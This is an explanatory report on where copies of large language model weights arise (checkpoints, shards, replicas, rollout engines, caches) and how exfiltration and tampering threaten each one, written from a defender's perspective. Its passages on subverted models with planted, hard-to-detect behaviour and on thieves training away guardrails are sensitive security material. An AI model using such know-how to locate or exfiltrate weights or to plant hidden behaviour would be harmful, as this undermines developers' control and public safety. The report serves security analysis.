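# Checkpoints, replicas and caches: where AI model weights are copied and how the copies are secured

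## How large models are trained and served, and why copies multiply

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers choose the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that turns input text into output text, and a training process then finds values for the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes weights as "large tables of numbers". *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports one trillion parameters, and the Hugging Face model card for its successor, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion.

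Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and argued that stealing the weights would give a thief the product of all that spending, along with the data and algorithmic work behind the model. Weights must be in a computer's memory to be used, and models this large need many computers. Training, saving and serving a model each create further copies, which differ in what they contain, how long they last and who can reach them.

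### Weights, gradients and optimizer state

Training repeats one short cycle. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and a formula scores the errors. A backward pass through the network then computes each weight's gradient, which measures how the score would change if that weight moved slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust all the weights a little. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 this way on 15.5 trillion tokens.

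The gradients of any single batch are noisy, so optimizers usually keep a memory of earlier ones. Adam, among the most popular, keeps two running values for each weight: *m*, an average of recent gradients (the momentum), and *v*, an average of their squares (the variance). In the simplified form that *LLMTailor* (2026) gives, the update of a weight *w* is

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way takes large steps; one whose gradients swing back and forth takes small ones. Since *m* and *v* exist for every weight, Adam adds two numbers for each one in the model.

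Mixed-precision training keeps two copies of the weights: a 16-bit copy for the heavy calculation and a 32-bit master copy that receives the updates. Chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) than with 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each), but a single update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) added up the resulting memory, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that count as its convention.

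| Item | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Optimizer state: master weights (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimizer state: momentum (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimizer state: variance (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total during training | 16 | 16 TB |

The count includes the master weights in the 12 bytes per parameter of optimizer state because only the optimizer uses them. This label can mislead, because an optimizer file that follows this layout contains the whole model at higher precision than the weights file beside it. The optimizer file therefore needs at least the same protection.

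A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a training run can resume, leaves out the gradients, since the next step computes new ones. That leaves 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 TB for a one-trillion-parameter model, compared with 2 TB for its 16-bit weights. *LLMTailor* also gives a ratio of at least seven to one. Real checkpoints are close to this size, though often slightly smaller. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for a checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, save only 12 bytes per parameter, because their software rebuilds the 16-bit weights from the master copy on loading. Their checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model is 1,863 GiB (about 2.0 TB), of which less than 0.04 GiB is data other than the master weights and Adam's two values.

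Checkpoint size also depends on the optimizer. *Motif 3* (2026) notes that Muon, a newer method, keeps a single momentum buffer per parameter. Developers who use Muon generally still train some parts of the model with Adam. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, so the 14 TB figure, which follows the convention for Adam, is not an estimate of that model's checkpoints.

Copies made for serving have shrunk much further. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the published files of Kimi K2 at 958.52 GB, about one byte per parameter. Kimi K3 uses 4-bit weights, or half a byte each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters would need roughly 1.4 TB. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would keep growing and that their size would make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Parameter counts have grown, but file sizes have grown more slowly, and the assumption is weaker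 for serving copies than for checkpoints.

### Why one model occupies thousands of chips

Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and no single GPU can hold a large model in training. When Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote, a 32 GB GPU ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters under the simplest method. Nvidia's B200 has about 179 GiB, so the 16 TB of a one-trillion-parameter model would need at least 84 of them, not counting activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

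Training a large model in a reasonable time takes far more GPUs than holding it in memory does. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that 1,024 GPUs of their day could hold a trillion-parameter model during training, with 16 GB on each, but that training might take more than a year. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train. A developer would need 4,000 GPUs running at once to finish even 1,000 GPU-years of training in three months.

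Developers can spread training across chips in two ways, and they usually combine them. One is to split the model into shards, so that each chip holds one piece, which puts parts of the weights on more machines. The other is to give several groups of chips a replica each and feed each group different data, which creates more complete copies of the weights. Hardware in a large cluster also fails regularly, which is the main reason developers save checkpoints.

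### From the first training step to a user's answer

The first copy of a model's weights is a set of random numbers in the memory of the training chips, and it becomes valuable gradually as training proceeds. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which can involve making two copies. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) describes an asynchronous save, in which the software first copies the training state into the machine's main memory, then writes that copy to storage in the background while training continues. Each save in progress keeps one such copy in memory.

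After this first long phase, developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. This requires training and inference at the same time, so copies of the weights multiply quickly. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes one such run at the data company Snowflake in enough detail to count the copies. The run used four machines with eight GPUs each. One machine trained a 125-billion-parameter model, which has a further 51-billion-parameter lookup table that stayed fixed. This machine kept the 32-bit weights, gradients and optimizer state, about 1.4 TiB in all, in its main memory. The other three machines ran six inference engines, each with its own 16-bit copy of the model spread over four GPUs. After every training step, on average 22 minutes apart, the trainer sent about 260 GB of new weights to the engines in around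 19 seconds. At the fifteenth step, the trainer also saved a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming the run and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for evaluation and serving.

This small job then had nine copies of the trained weights: one in the trainer's memory, six in the engines and two in storage. Moonshot AI can update the weights of its Kimi K2 model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds, according to the PyPI page for its update tool, *Checkpoint Engine*. Moving an entire model quickly is routine inside a training cluster.

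People also make copies in the course of their work. Researchers take a version to test it, engineers convert it to another format, and an administrator backs up the storage system. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting models from nation-states, said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected laboratories to move them back into data centres.

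Once the developer releases the model, inference servers fetch the weights, often cache them locally for faster restarts, and load them into the memory of their chips. When a user sends a question, the server runs the text through the weights and produces the answer token by token. A popular service needs many replicas because one set of chips can serve only a limited number of users. The table shows the whole route, with sizes for a one-trillion-parameter model trained with Adam.

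| Where the copy sits | What it contains | Size of one full set | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training chips | Working weights, gradients and optimizer state, in shards or replicas | 16 TB | Until the job stops; the values change at every step |
| Main memory of the training machines | State moved off the chips to save space, or a checkpoint on its way to storage | Up to 16 TB | The length of the job, or until the write finishes |
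| Checkpoint storage | Master weights, optimizer state, settings and progress of the run | 12–14 TB | Until someone deletes it or the disk is lost |
| Backups | Whatever the original contained | Same as the original | As long as the retention rules require, often beyond the original |
| Exported model files | Weights only | 0.5–2 TB | As long as the version is of interest |
| Researchers' development machines | Weights, whole or in part | Up to 2 TB | Until the user removes them |
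| Inference engines in reinforcement learning | Weights only | 0.5–2 TB per replica | Until the next update, often minutes |
| Systems of cloud providers and other partners | Usually weights only; checkpoints too if the partner hosts training | 0.5–14 TB | The length of the arrangement, plus any backups |
| Weight caches near inference servers | Weights only | 0.5–2 TB per cache | Until a new version or other data displaces them |
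| Memory of the inference chips | Weights, plus the KV cache | 0.5–2 TB per replica | As long as the server runs that model |

The KV cache in the last row contains no weights. It stores intermediate results from a user's text so that the server does not have to recompute them, and its exposure would harm the user's privacy more than the developer's control of the model. The sizes come from arithmetic and from developers who publish their methods. Closed laboratories may use other formats and optimizers, and they generally do not disclose how many replicas they run.

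### Exfiltration and tampering

One risk to any of these copies is exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it. Exfiltration harms confidentiality, and the owner cannot undo it because others may already have copied the file again. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". The sources it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

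Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a thief who runs the weights independently escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's guardrails. RAND named only two things the thief would need besides the weights, the architecture and enough computing power for inference, and put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

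Inference doesn't use the momentum and variance values, so someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need them. They matter more to someone who wants to continue the training run. *LLMTailor* warns that resuming without them can cause large spikes or noisy updates, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats them as essential to a successful restart. A full checkpoint also records the position in the training data and, in the format of Tao and colleagues, the run's configuration and a manifest of its data, which a competitor might value in their own right. But people who adapt published models routinely start new training from the weights alone, with a fresh optimizer, and the removal of guardrails that Nevo described is training of that kind. Leaving optimizer state out of an exported file therefore makes the file smaller but doesn't make its theft much less serious.

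Tampering is the unauthorized alteration of weights, checkpoints or the software that loads them. It harms integrity, the assurance that the model is still the one its developers made. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal sabotage fairly easily. Subversion is harder to find because nobody can read planted behaviour from a model's weights as a programmer reads code. An altered model can load normally and answer almost every question as before, and Microsoft likewise warns of changes that show only under specific conditions. Banerjee and Aarne also include training data in their definition of integrity, and they rank poisoned data, rather than altered files, as the main route of attack. Their argument therefore gives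 stronger support to the claim that a changed model is hard to recognize than to the claim that anyone is likely to change one by editing a stored copy.

Each additional copy of the weights is another place from which they could be stolen or leaked. The risk from tampering depends more on a copy's position in the chain than on the number of copies, because an altered checkpoint passes its changes on to everything developers later derive from it, while an altered cache affects only the servers that load it. Extra copies can even help against tampering, since a defender can compare them and restore a sound one, if someone made it before the alteration and kept it out of the intruder's reach.

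Research on the two risks is just as uneven. RAND's 2024 study, the best-known work on weight security and the source of the five security levels that laboratories now cite, covers only theft, copying and mimicry. It names integrity as important but leaves it out of scope; Nevo said his team had decided to start with confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels and gives concrete guidance. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) narrows the gap with a design meant to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of weights, but it covers only purpose-built facilities for models that have finished training. Many controls against theft, such as strict limits on who can log in, also make tampering harder, but meeting one of RAND's 2024 levels shows much more about a laboratory's defences against theft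 than about its ability to notice a changed checkpoint.

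## Checkpoints: the saved states of a training run

Checkpoints contain more than any other copy that training produces, and they often last the longest. The training job also copies them from the machines' memory to shared storage, where people and programs outside the job can read them. Developers accept this because hardware fails so often that a run of several weeks could hardly finish without checkpoints.

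### How a save works

No single machine holds all of a large model during training, so the GPUs have to save it together. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) describes how this works at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. At the first save, each GPU's training process lists the pieces of the model and optimizer state that it holds, and a coordinating process merges the lists. Replicas hold identical weights, so the coordinator assigns each piece to only one process and divides the writing evenly among the processes. This planning took 62 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, but later saves in the same session reuse the plan.

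The save is asynchronous, so training pauses only while each process copies its share to main memory. In ByteDance's earlier system, described in *MegaScale* (2024), the pause lasted several seconds. With ByteCheckpoint, it averaged 0.59 seconds in the 8,960-GPU run. The whole save, including the upload to shared storage, took 51 seconds.

Every process writes one file of weights, one of optimizer state and one of smaller items, such as the state of the random number generator. Some processes also record how far they have read in the training data. On 8,960 GPUs this comes to at least about 27,000 files. A separate metadata file records which part of which table of numbers each shard contains and where in the files to find it. Some common file formats can run code when a program loads them, so someone with write access to a checkpoint may be able to run code on the machine that loads it,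 as well as change the numbers it contains.

ByteDance puts new checkpoints on solid-state drives. Once the files pass a set age, the storage system moves them to slower, cheaper hard disks but keeps their original paths so that jobs can still find them.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports storage measurements from 55 days of training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Each save wrote 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, and took between 18 and 32 seconds depending on the phase of training. Nearly all the machines wrote at once, and the average write request spent 93% of its time in a queue. Most machines set aside about 48 GB of main memory for outgoing shards when training began and reused that memory at every save. Unless the software clears it, part of the last checkpoint probably stays there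 until the next save, which in this run was usually more than two hours later.

### Resuming on the same chips or on different ones

After a failure, new processes read the metadata file, load their shards, and restore the step number and the position in the training data. They then repeat the work done since that checkpoint was saved. ByteDance loaded the 405-billion-parameter model in about two minutes. Lablup found that sessions took an average of 33 minutes to load both their checkpoint and their training data.

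The number of chips often changes between a save and a load, because engineers have removed faulty machines or moved the model to a smaller cluster for its next stage. The loading software then has to divide the model differently, which engineers call resharding. Suppose eight processes each saved three rows of a 24-row table, and six processes now load it. Each needs four rows, so the first process reads all of the first file and one row of the second, using the positions in the metadata file to find them. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), a widely used tool, does this automatically. The Kempner Institute's *Resharding*, a guide to training software that relies on the tool, explains that a checkpoint written on 32 GPUs can load on 64, 16, 8 or one.

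Splitting a checkpoint into thousands of files does not keep it secret. The information that a legitimate job uses to reassemble the model is stored beside those files, so anyone who can read the whole directory can reassemble it too.

Resharding during loading has one incidental security benefit, which is that it makes extra copies of the checkpoint unnecessary. ByteDance previously ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a second version. When training had to resume, such a job took 31 minutes on average, and each new version fitted only one arrangement of chips.

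### How often developers save

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, still a common reference for failure rates, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours, according to Lablup. Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, also at Meta. On Lablup's 504-GPU cluster, a session ended abnormally every 56 hours on average.

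Frequent saves reduce the work that a failure destroys, but each one costs time. Young published a rule for balancing the two in 1974, and Daly later refined it. If *S* is the time for which a save stops training, *T* the interval between saves and *M* the mean time between failures, the share of time lost is about

*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work, since a failure on average strikes halfway between two saves. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), this average holds whatever the statistical pattern of the failures. Lablup's measurements fit it reasonably well: the mean loss was 0.98 hours, and the interval for most of the run was 2.2 hours. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

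*T* ≈ √(2 × *S* × *M*)

For a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the interval is √(2 × 1 × 180) = √360, or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes 5.3% of the time and repeated work another 5.3%. This version of the rule leaves out restart time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) includes it, but the correction is small. With a ten-minute restart, its formula gives 20.5 minutes for the same example.

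A 60-day run that saves every 19 minutes writes about 4,550 checkpoints. If the model has one trillion parameters and is trained with Adam, each checkpoint takes 14 TB and together they would fill 64 PB. Meta had 240 PB of storage for all of its Llama 3 pretraining. Real runs seem to write fewer checkpoints. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, the storage company VAST Data surveyed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large runs, an average of about 2,100 per run, and Lablup counted 523 over 55 days.

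One reason is that saving too rarely wastes little training time when failures are uncommon. In the main phase of the Solar Open run, the team saved every 134 minutes, although the rule gave an interval of 45. Lablup puts the loss at 2.2% of training time, compared with about 1.3% at the optimal interval. Faster saves justify shorter intervals. ByteCheckpoint stalls training for 0.59 seconds per save, which would justify saving every two minutes at Llama 3's failure rate. However, storage that needs 51 seconds to receive each checkpoint would then be busy almost half the time.

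### Recovery copies in memory

Newer systems avoid this limit by keeping the most recent recovery copies in memory. GEMINI, a 2023 research system unrelated to Google's model, stores checkpoints in the main memory of other machines in the cluster, typically once a minute. Google used a related method for its Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) credits redundant in-memory copies of the model state with raising the productive share of the largest training job from 85% to 97%. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system that saves at every training step and takes 13 to 16 seconds to recover and load the state, compared with 71 to 166 seconds for GEMINI.

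Main memory loses its contents when the power fails, so *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) concludes that developers need checkpoints in storage as well as in memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps frequent, compressed updates in each machine's own memory and in a neighbour's, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. A crashed program can recover from local memory, and a machine that replaces a broken one can recover from the neighbour's memory, but if a whole rack loses power, training can recover only from remote storage. TierCheck deletes the copies in memory only after the corresponding full checkpoint is saved in remote storage.

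ByteDance's ByteRobust system backs up each machine's training state at every step, in the memory and on the solid-state drives of both that machine and a partner machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) explains that the system also avoids relying on the remote file system, in which the company had counted 1,104 errors.

At Meta's largest scale, the cluster runs 10 to 20 replicas. When one fails, the others continue, and the failed replica recovers by fetching the current state from a healthy one. A single replica still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. This interval is longer than the 18 minutes between failures, which is workable only because most failures no longer require the job to restart from a stored checkpoint. The failure rate alone therefore no longer determines how many checkpoints a developer stores.

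*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) addresses failures that stop the training program but leave the hardware usable. It keeps the working state in GPU memory and passes it to a replacement process, which doesn't have to reload anything or repeat completed steps. When the hardware needs a reset or repair, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints. Such cases are common. Restarting on the same hardware resolved only 22.7% of the failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs.

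| System | Where the newest recovery copy sits | Tested on | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteCheckpoint | Shared storage | 8,960 GPUs | Training stops for 0.59 s per save | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteRobust | Memory and drives of the training machines | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% productive time | *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* |
| FT-HSDP | Other running replicas | About 98,000 GPUs | Productive time up from 44% to 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |
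| TierCheck | Local and neighbouring memory | 16 GPUs | Recovery from broken machines 1.8–3.5 times faster | Han and colleagues |
| Leto | GPU memory of the same machine | Up to 72 GPUs | Recovery 3.6–6.5 times faster | Kim and colleagues |

The results of the small tests in this table may not hold at larger scale. The Solar Open team hit a storage bottleneck on 60 machines that had not appeared in trials on two to four machines, and Leto's results for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs come from simulation.

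Recovery copies in memory add little to the risk of theft, because the same machines already hold shards of the running model and each save replaces the last. Copies on local drives add more risk, because a machine removed from the run may still have part of a recent checkpoint on its drive. ByteRobust removes suspect machines readily, sometimes a whole group at a time to be sure of catching the faulty one. Staff need to erase the checkpoint data before a removed machine goes to repair or to another user.

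### Which checkpoints developers keep

Recovery requires only the latest valid checkpoint. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a team on the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that keeps just two full checkpoints and always overwrites the older one, so a failure during a save leaves the newer one intact. In *A Practitioner's Guide*, the storage company MinIO suggests keeping the last three to five checkpoints for recovery and archiving occasional milestones.

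Some faults come to light only after several later checkpoints have inherited them. The Aurora team therefore also keeps a copy of the weights alone every 1,000 steps. If a model at step 15,000 turns out to have been going wrong since step 10,000, the team can return to the earlier weights and start the optimizer afresh, which it found made no significant difference to training. (*LLMTailor*, by contrast, warns of spikes after such a restart.)

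Faulty chips can also miscalculate without reporting an error. Google expected this to affect Gemini's training every week or two, and Meta's engineers sometimes needed several days to find the machine responsible. In one case, 32 adjacent weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Five checkpoints taken 19 minutes apart cover only about an hour and a half, so a system that kept only the latest five would often have deleted the last undamaged one before anyone understood the fault.

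Developers also keep checkpoints to measure how a model's abilities change during training, to start fine-tuning from a chosen point, or to merge several states into one, a use that *DataStates-LLM* mentions. ByteDance's evaluation jobs usually download a checkpoint soon after it appears, and demand for it then drops sharply. The company still keeps every checkpoint file to trace a model's history.

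The Solar Open team seems to have kept most of its checkpoints as well. All 523 saves, at 1,295 GB each, would take up 677 TB. Use of the shared storage rose by about 510 TB over the same period, mainly because of checkpoints. These two cases suggest that developers with enough storage often keep their checkpoints, even though storage costs are a good reason to delete them.

Deleting old checkpoints does little to prevent theft if the latest one remains in the same directory under the same permissions, because a thief needs only one good copy. Deletion helps more when it clears a separate location or removes the files of a finished project that nobody monitors any longer. It also shortens the time in which a mistaken permission can expose an old model, provided that the backups are deleted too.

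Deleting old checkpoints can make it harder to recover from tampering, because it can remove the sound older copy that a defender would restore. Keeping a few such copies in storage that the training job cannot change seems a better compromise than keeping all checkpoints where the job can change them or keeping only the last few.

### Who can read and change stored checkpoints

Much of the work that uses checkpoints happens outside the training job that saved them. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 times that a job at ByteDance had to load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips. Evaluation accounted for 19,844 of these and moves to another stage of training for 13,080, while only 1,870 resumed an interrupted pretraining run. The count leaves out restarts on an unchanged arrangement, so it understates the share of recovery. It also includes image and video models.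 Even so, if only the training job could access the checkpoint store, much of a developer's other work would stop.

The workflows that these companies describe imply roughly the following needs.

| Person, service or job | Access it normally needs |
|---|---|
| Training job | Write new checkpoints and read recent ones; delete or overwrite old ones if it manages retention itself |
| Evaluation jobs | Read the weights |
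| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning jobs | Read one starting checkpoint; write their own elsewhere |
| Conversion and export jobs | Read a checkpoint and write another copy |
| Services that move or back up files | Read, copy and sometimes delete everything |
| Storage administrators | Often full access, because they maintain the system |
| Engineers investigating a fault | Read the checkpoints from around the time it began |

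Most of these users need to read checkpoints but not write to them, and many need only the weights. Hardly anyone needs to alter a finished checkpoint. The exception is a job that reuses old files, as on Aurora, but its software could write a new file and delete the old one instead. A developer could therefore sign each checkpoint and make it unchangeable as soon as it is saved, with little disruption to ordinary work. Limiting reads is harder because so many jobs legitimately need them. Encrypting the stored files protects the data if a disk is lost, but an account with permission to read the files normally receives the decrypted contents.

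Other companies may also help run the systems that hold checkpoints, though this does not mean they can open the files. ByteDance's platform serves cloud customers as well as ByteDance staff, and users choose where to save, from local disks for debugging to shared file systems for formal training. Five organizations shared the monitoring data from the Solar Open cluster, including Nvidia's Korean branch and VAST Data, which supplied the storage. VAST Data can also observe how often its customers save and how much they write.

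The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish how many intermediate checkpoints they keep, how long they keep them, or how many employees and jobs can read them. ByteDance's figures are the most detailed here, but they cover jobs rather than people with permission to read the checkpoints.

### What an unfinished model can do

Pretraining, the long first phase, teaches a model mainly to predict text. Developers generally teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests afterwards, during post-training. A pretraining checkpoint may therefore have little or no safety training, so someone who stole one might not need to train away its guardrails, as Nevo described a thief having to do with a released model.

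The same checkpoint also lacks whatever abilities the later stages add. Post-training now supplies much of a model's skill at reasoning, as well as its readiness to answer questions. A checkpoint from the first weeks of a run is probably of little use. One from the end of pretraining already contains what the model learned in the most expensive phase, and a competitor with its own data and chips could finish training it. Checkpoints from late in post-training may be the most sensitive, since they can have nearly all the abilities of the final model before its safety training is complete. Whether they do depends largely on the order in which the developer trains for ability and for safety.

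Tests of the released version don't show how earlier checkpoints behave. A model that refuses a dangerous request after its last round of training may have answered it a few rounds earlier, and the checkpoint saved then keeps that behaviour for as long as the file exists. Access rules that treat every checkpoint before release as a draft would give some of the most capable and least restricted copies the weakest protection.

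## Shards and replicas inside a running training job

Between checkpoints, the newest version of a model exists only in the memory of the machines training it. How much of the model each machine holds depends on how the developer divides the work. Developers choose the division for speed and memory, so any protection it gives against theft is a side effect.

### Ways to divide a model

Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of the training text. The GPUs combine their gradients at every step, which keeps the copies identical. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each GPU has to run the entire model, so data parallelism alone works only for models that fit on one GPU.

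Tensor parallelism cuts each large table of weights into slices, one for each GPU in a group. The GPUs work on the same layer at the same time and constantly exchange results, so developers usually keep the group inside one machine. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few whole layers, and each GPU passes its results to the next.

Fully sharded training is a form of data parallelism that duplicates less data across GPUs. The ZeRO method of Rajbhandari and colleagues has three levels. ZeRO-1 divides only the optimizer state among the GPUs, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 divides the weights as well. Under ZeRO-3, each GPU stores its own share of each layer, fetches the rest just before using that layer, and then discards what it fetched.

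The table shows the results for a job on machines with eight GPUs each.

| Method | Share of the weights on one GPU | Share on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-2 | All | All, eight times over |
| Tensor parallelism, 8-way | 1/8 | All, once |
| Pipeline parallelism, 16 stages | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Tensor and pipeline parallelism together, 8 × 16 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| ZeRO-3 over 128 GPUs | 1/128, plus the layers in use | 1/16, plus the layers in use |

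Many recent models, including Kimi K2, also use expert parallelism. Their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Developers place different experts on different GPUs.

### The layout of Llama 3 405B

Meta published the full layout of its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). On 16,384 GPUs, the company combined 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism:

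8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384

Tensor and pipeline parallelism divide the working weights, so each GPU computes with

405 billion ÷ (8 × 16) ≈ 3.2 billion parameters

The weights on each GPU take up 6.3 GB in 16-bit form, out of its 80 GB of memory. The job holds 128 copies of the whole model for data parallelism, and their working weights total about 104 TB.

Meta's machines have eight GPUs each, so if each tensor group stays inside one machine, that machine holds a sixteenth of the model, or about 25 billion parameters. The model's 126 layers fit this split. Meta could give eight layers to each of the 16 pipeline positions except the first and last, which have seven because they also handle the model's input and output.

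Meta also divided the optimizer state among the data-parallel GPUs, so each GPU holds only 1/16,384 of it, or about 0.3 GB at 12 bytes per parameter. The cluster has 128 sets of working weights but only one set of optimizer state, which includes the 32-bit master weights. The 128 sets are temporary, because the software also stores the working weights in shards. Each GPU assembles its 3.2 billion parameters for the forward pass and keeps them for the backward pass to avoid fetching them twice.

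The number of copies changed during the run. An earlier configuration with 8,192 GPUs had 64 copies. For training on very long texts, Meta reduced data parallelism to 8-way and added 16-way context parallelism. Context parallelism divides the text rather than the weights, so the cluster again had 128 copies (8 × 16).

### Recovery copies and spare machines

If a machine in this layout fails, other machines still have its weights, but its part of the optimizer state is gone. Recovery from memory therefore requires a second copy of each shard of the training state.

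*PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that alternately overwrites two buffers in each machine's main memory, much as the Aurora team does with its stored checkpoints. A partner machine uses two more buffers in the same way. The state of one GPU can therefore be in five places, including the GPU itself, although some copies may be incomplete at any moment.

ByteDance places each backup outside all the parallel groups of the GPU it came from, because its ByteRobust system sometimes removes a whole group at once. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that this slows training by less than 0.9%. The backups roughly double the training state each machine holds but allow fast recovery. Han and colleagues loaded the state of 20-billion-parameter models in about five seconds from a machine's own memory and in under ten from a neighbour's.

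Some systems keep the recovery copy on separate machines. In *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the network delivers each step's gradients to both the training GPUs and a "shadow cluster" of ordinary processors. The shadow cluster applies the gradients to its own copy of the model, so it always has a current checkpoint. An inventory that listed only GPU machines would omit this complete copy.

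Spare machines add less risk because they do not need any weights while they wait. ByteDance keeps four ready for a job on 1,024 machines, which it estimates is enough to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time. The spares install the software, check their own hardware and wait in a low-power mode until the job needs them. Google also kept some of its chips as hot standbys when it trained *Gemini*. A spare can join the job at short notice, so it should have the same protection as an active machine.

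### Fresh weights for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning runs, such as Snowflake's, keep complete replicas of the model outside the training machines and send them new weights after each update. These replicas produce the model's attempts at its tasks, a stage called rollout. Rollout takes more than 70% of the time in the agent training described in *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the system described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), each update also clears the KV cache, so the model never combines stored results from different versions of itself.

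The trainer and the rollout workers usually divide the model differently, because only the trainer needs room for gradients and optimizer state. The transfer software therefore has to work out which parts each rollout worker needs. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeightBridge* that many frameworks skip this step and send every worker a full copy. Their library sends each worker only the parts it needs. They wanted to save time, since transfers stalled the GPUs for up to 27% of the run in one production job, but the method also puts less of the model on each worker.

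A whole model can move within a cluster in a second or two, while a transfer between distant data centres can take more than an hour. *fabric-lib* (2025) and *LlamaRL* (2025) report times for transfers directly between GPUs, and *NeMo-DCR* gives a full-checkpoint baseline for transfers between regions of Amazon's cloud.

| What moves | Route | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion parameters | 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs | 1.3 seconds | *fabric-lib* |
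| Several terabytes of weights | Across thousands of GPUs | About 2 seconds | *LlamaRL* |
| 247 GB checkpoint | Between two cloud regions, through storage | 12.5 minutes | *NeMo-DCR* |
| Checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model | Between two cloud regions, through storage | 87.5 minutes | *NeMo-DCR* |

When sending weights over long distances, developers increasingly send only the changes, known as a delta. *NeMo-DCR* reports that a reinforcement learning step changed only 0.6–1.2% of the 16-bit values in the six open models tested. A delta is not a usable model by itself because it works only with the exact version of the weights it was computed from. However, the trainer has to keep another copy of that version to compute the delta. For a 550-billion-parameter model, 32 training processes each kept about 36 GB of the previous weights in main memory, which adds up to slightly more than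 one full set.

Temporary copies of the weights can also exist on the way to the rollout GPUs. The system in *Laminar* (2025) runs relay programs that hold the newest weights in the rollout machines' main memory, so that a GPU can load them when needed.

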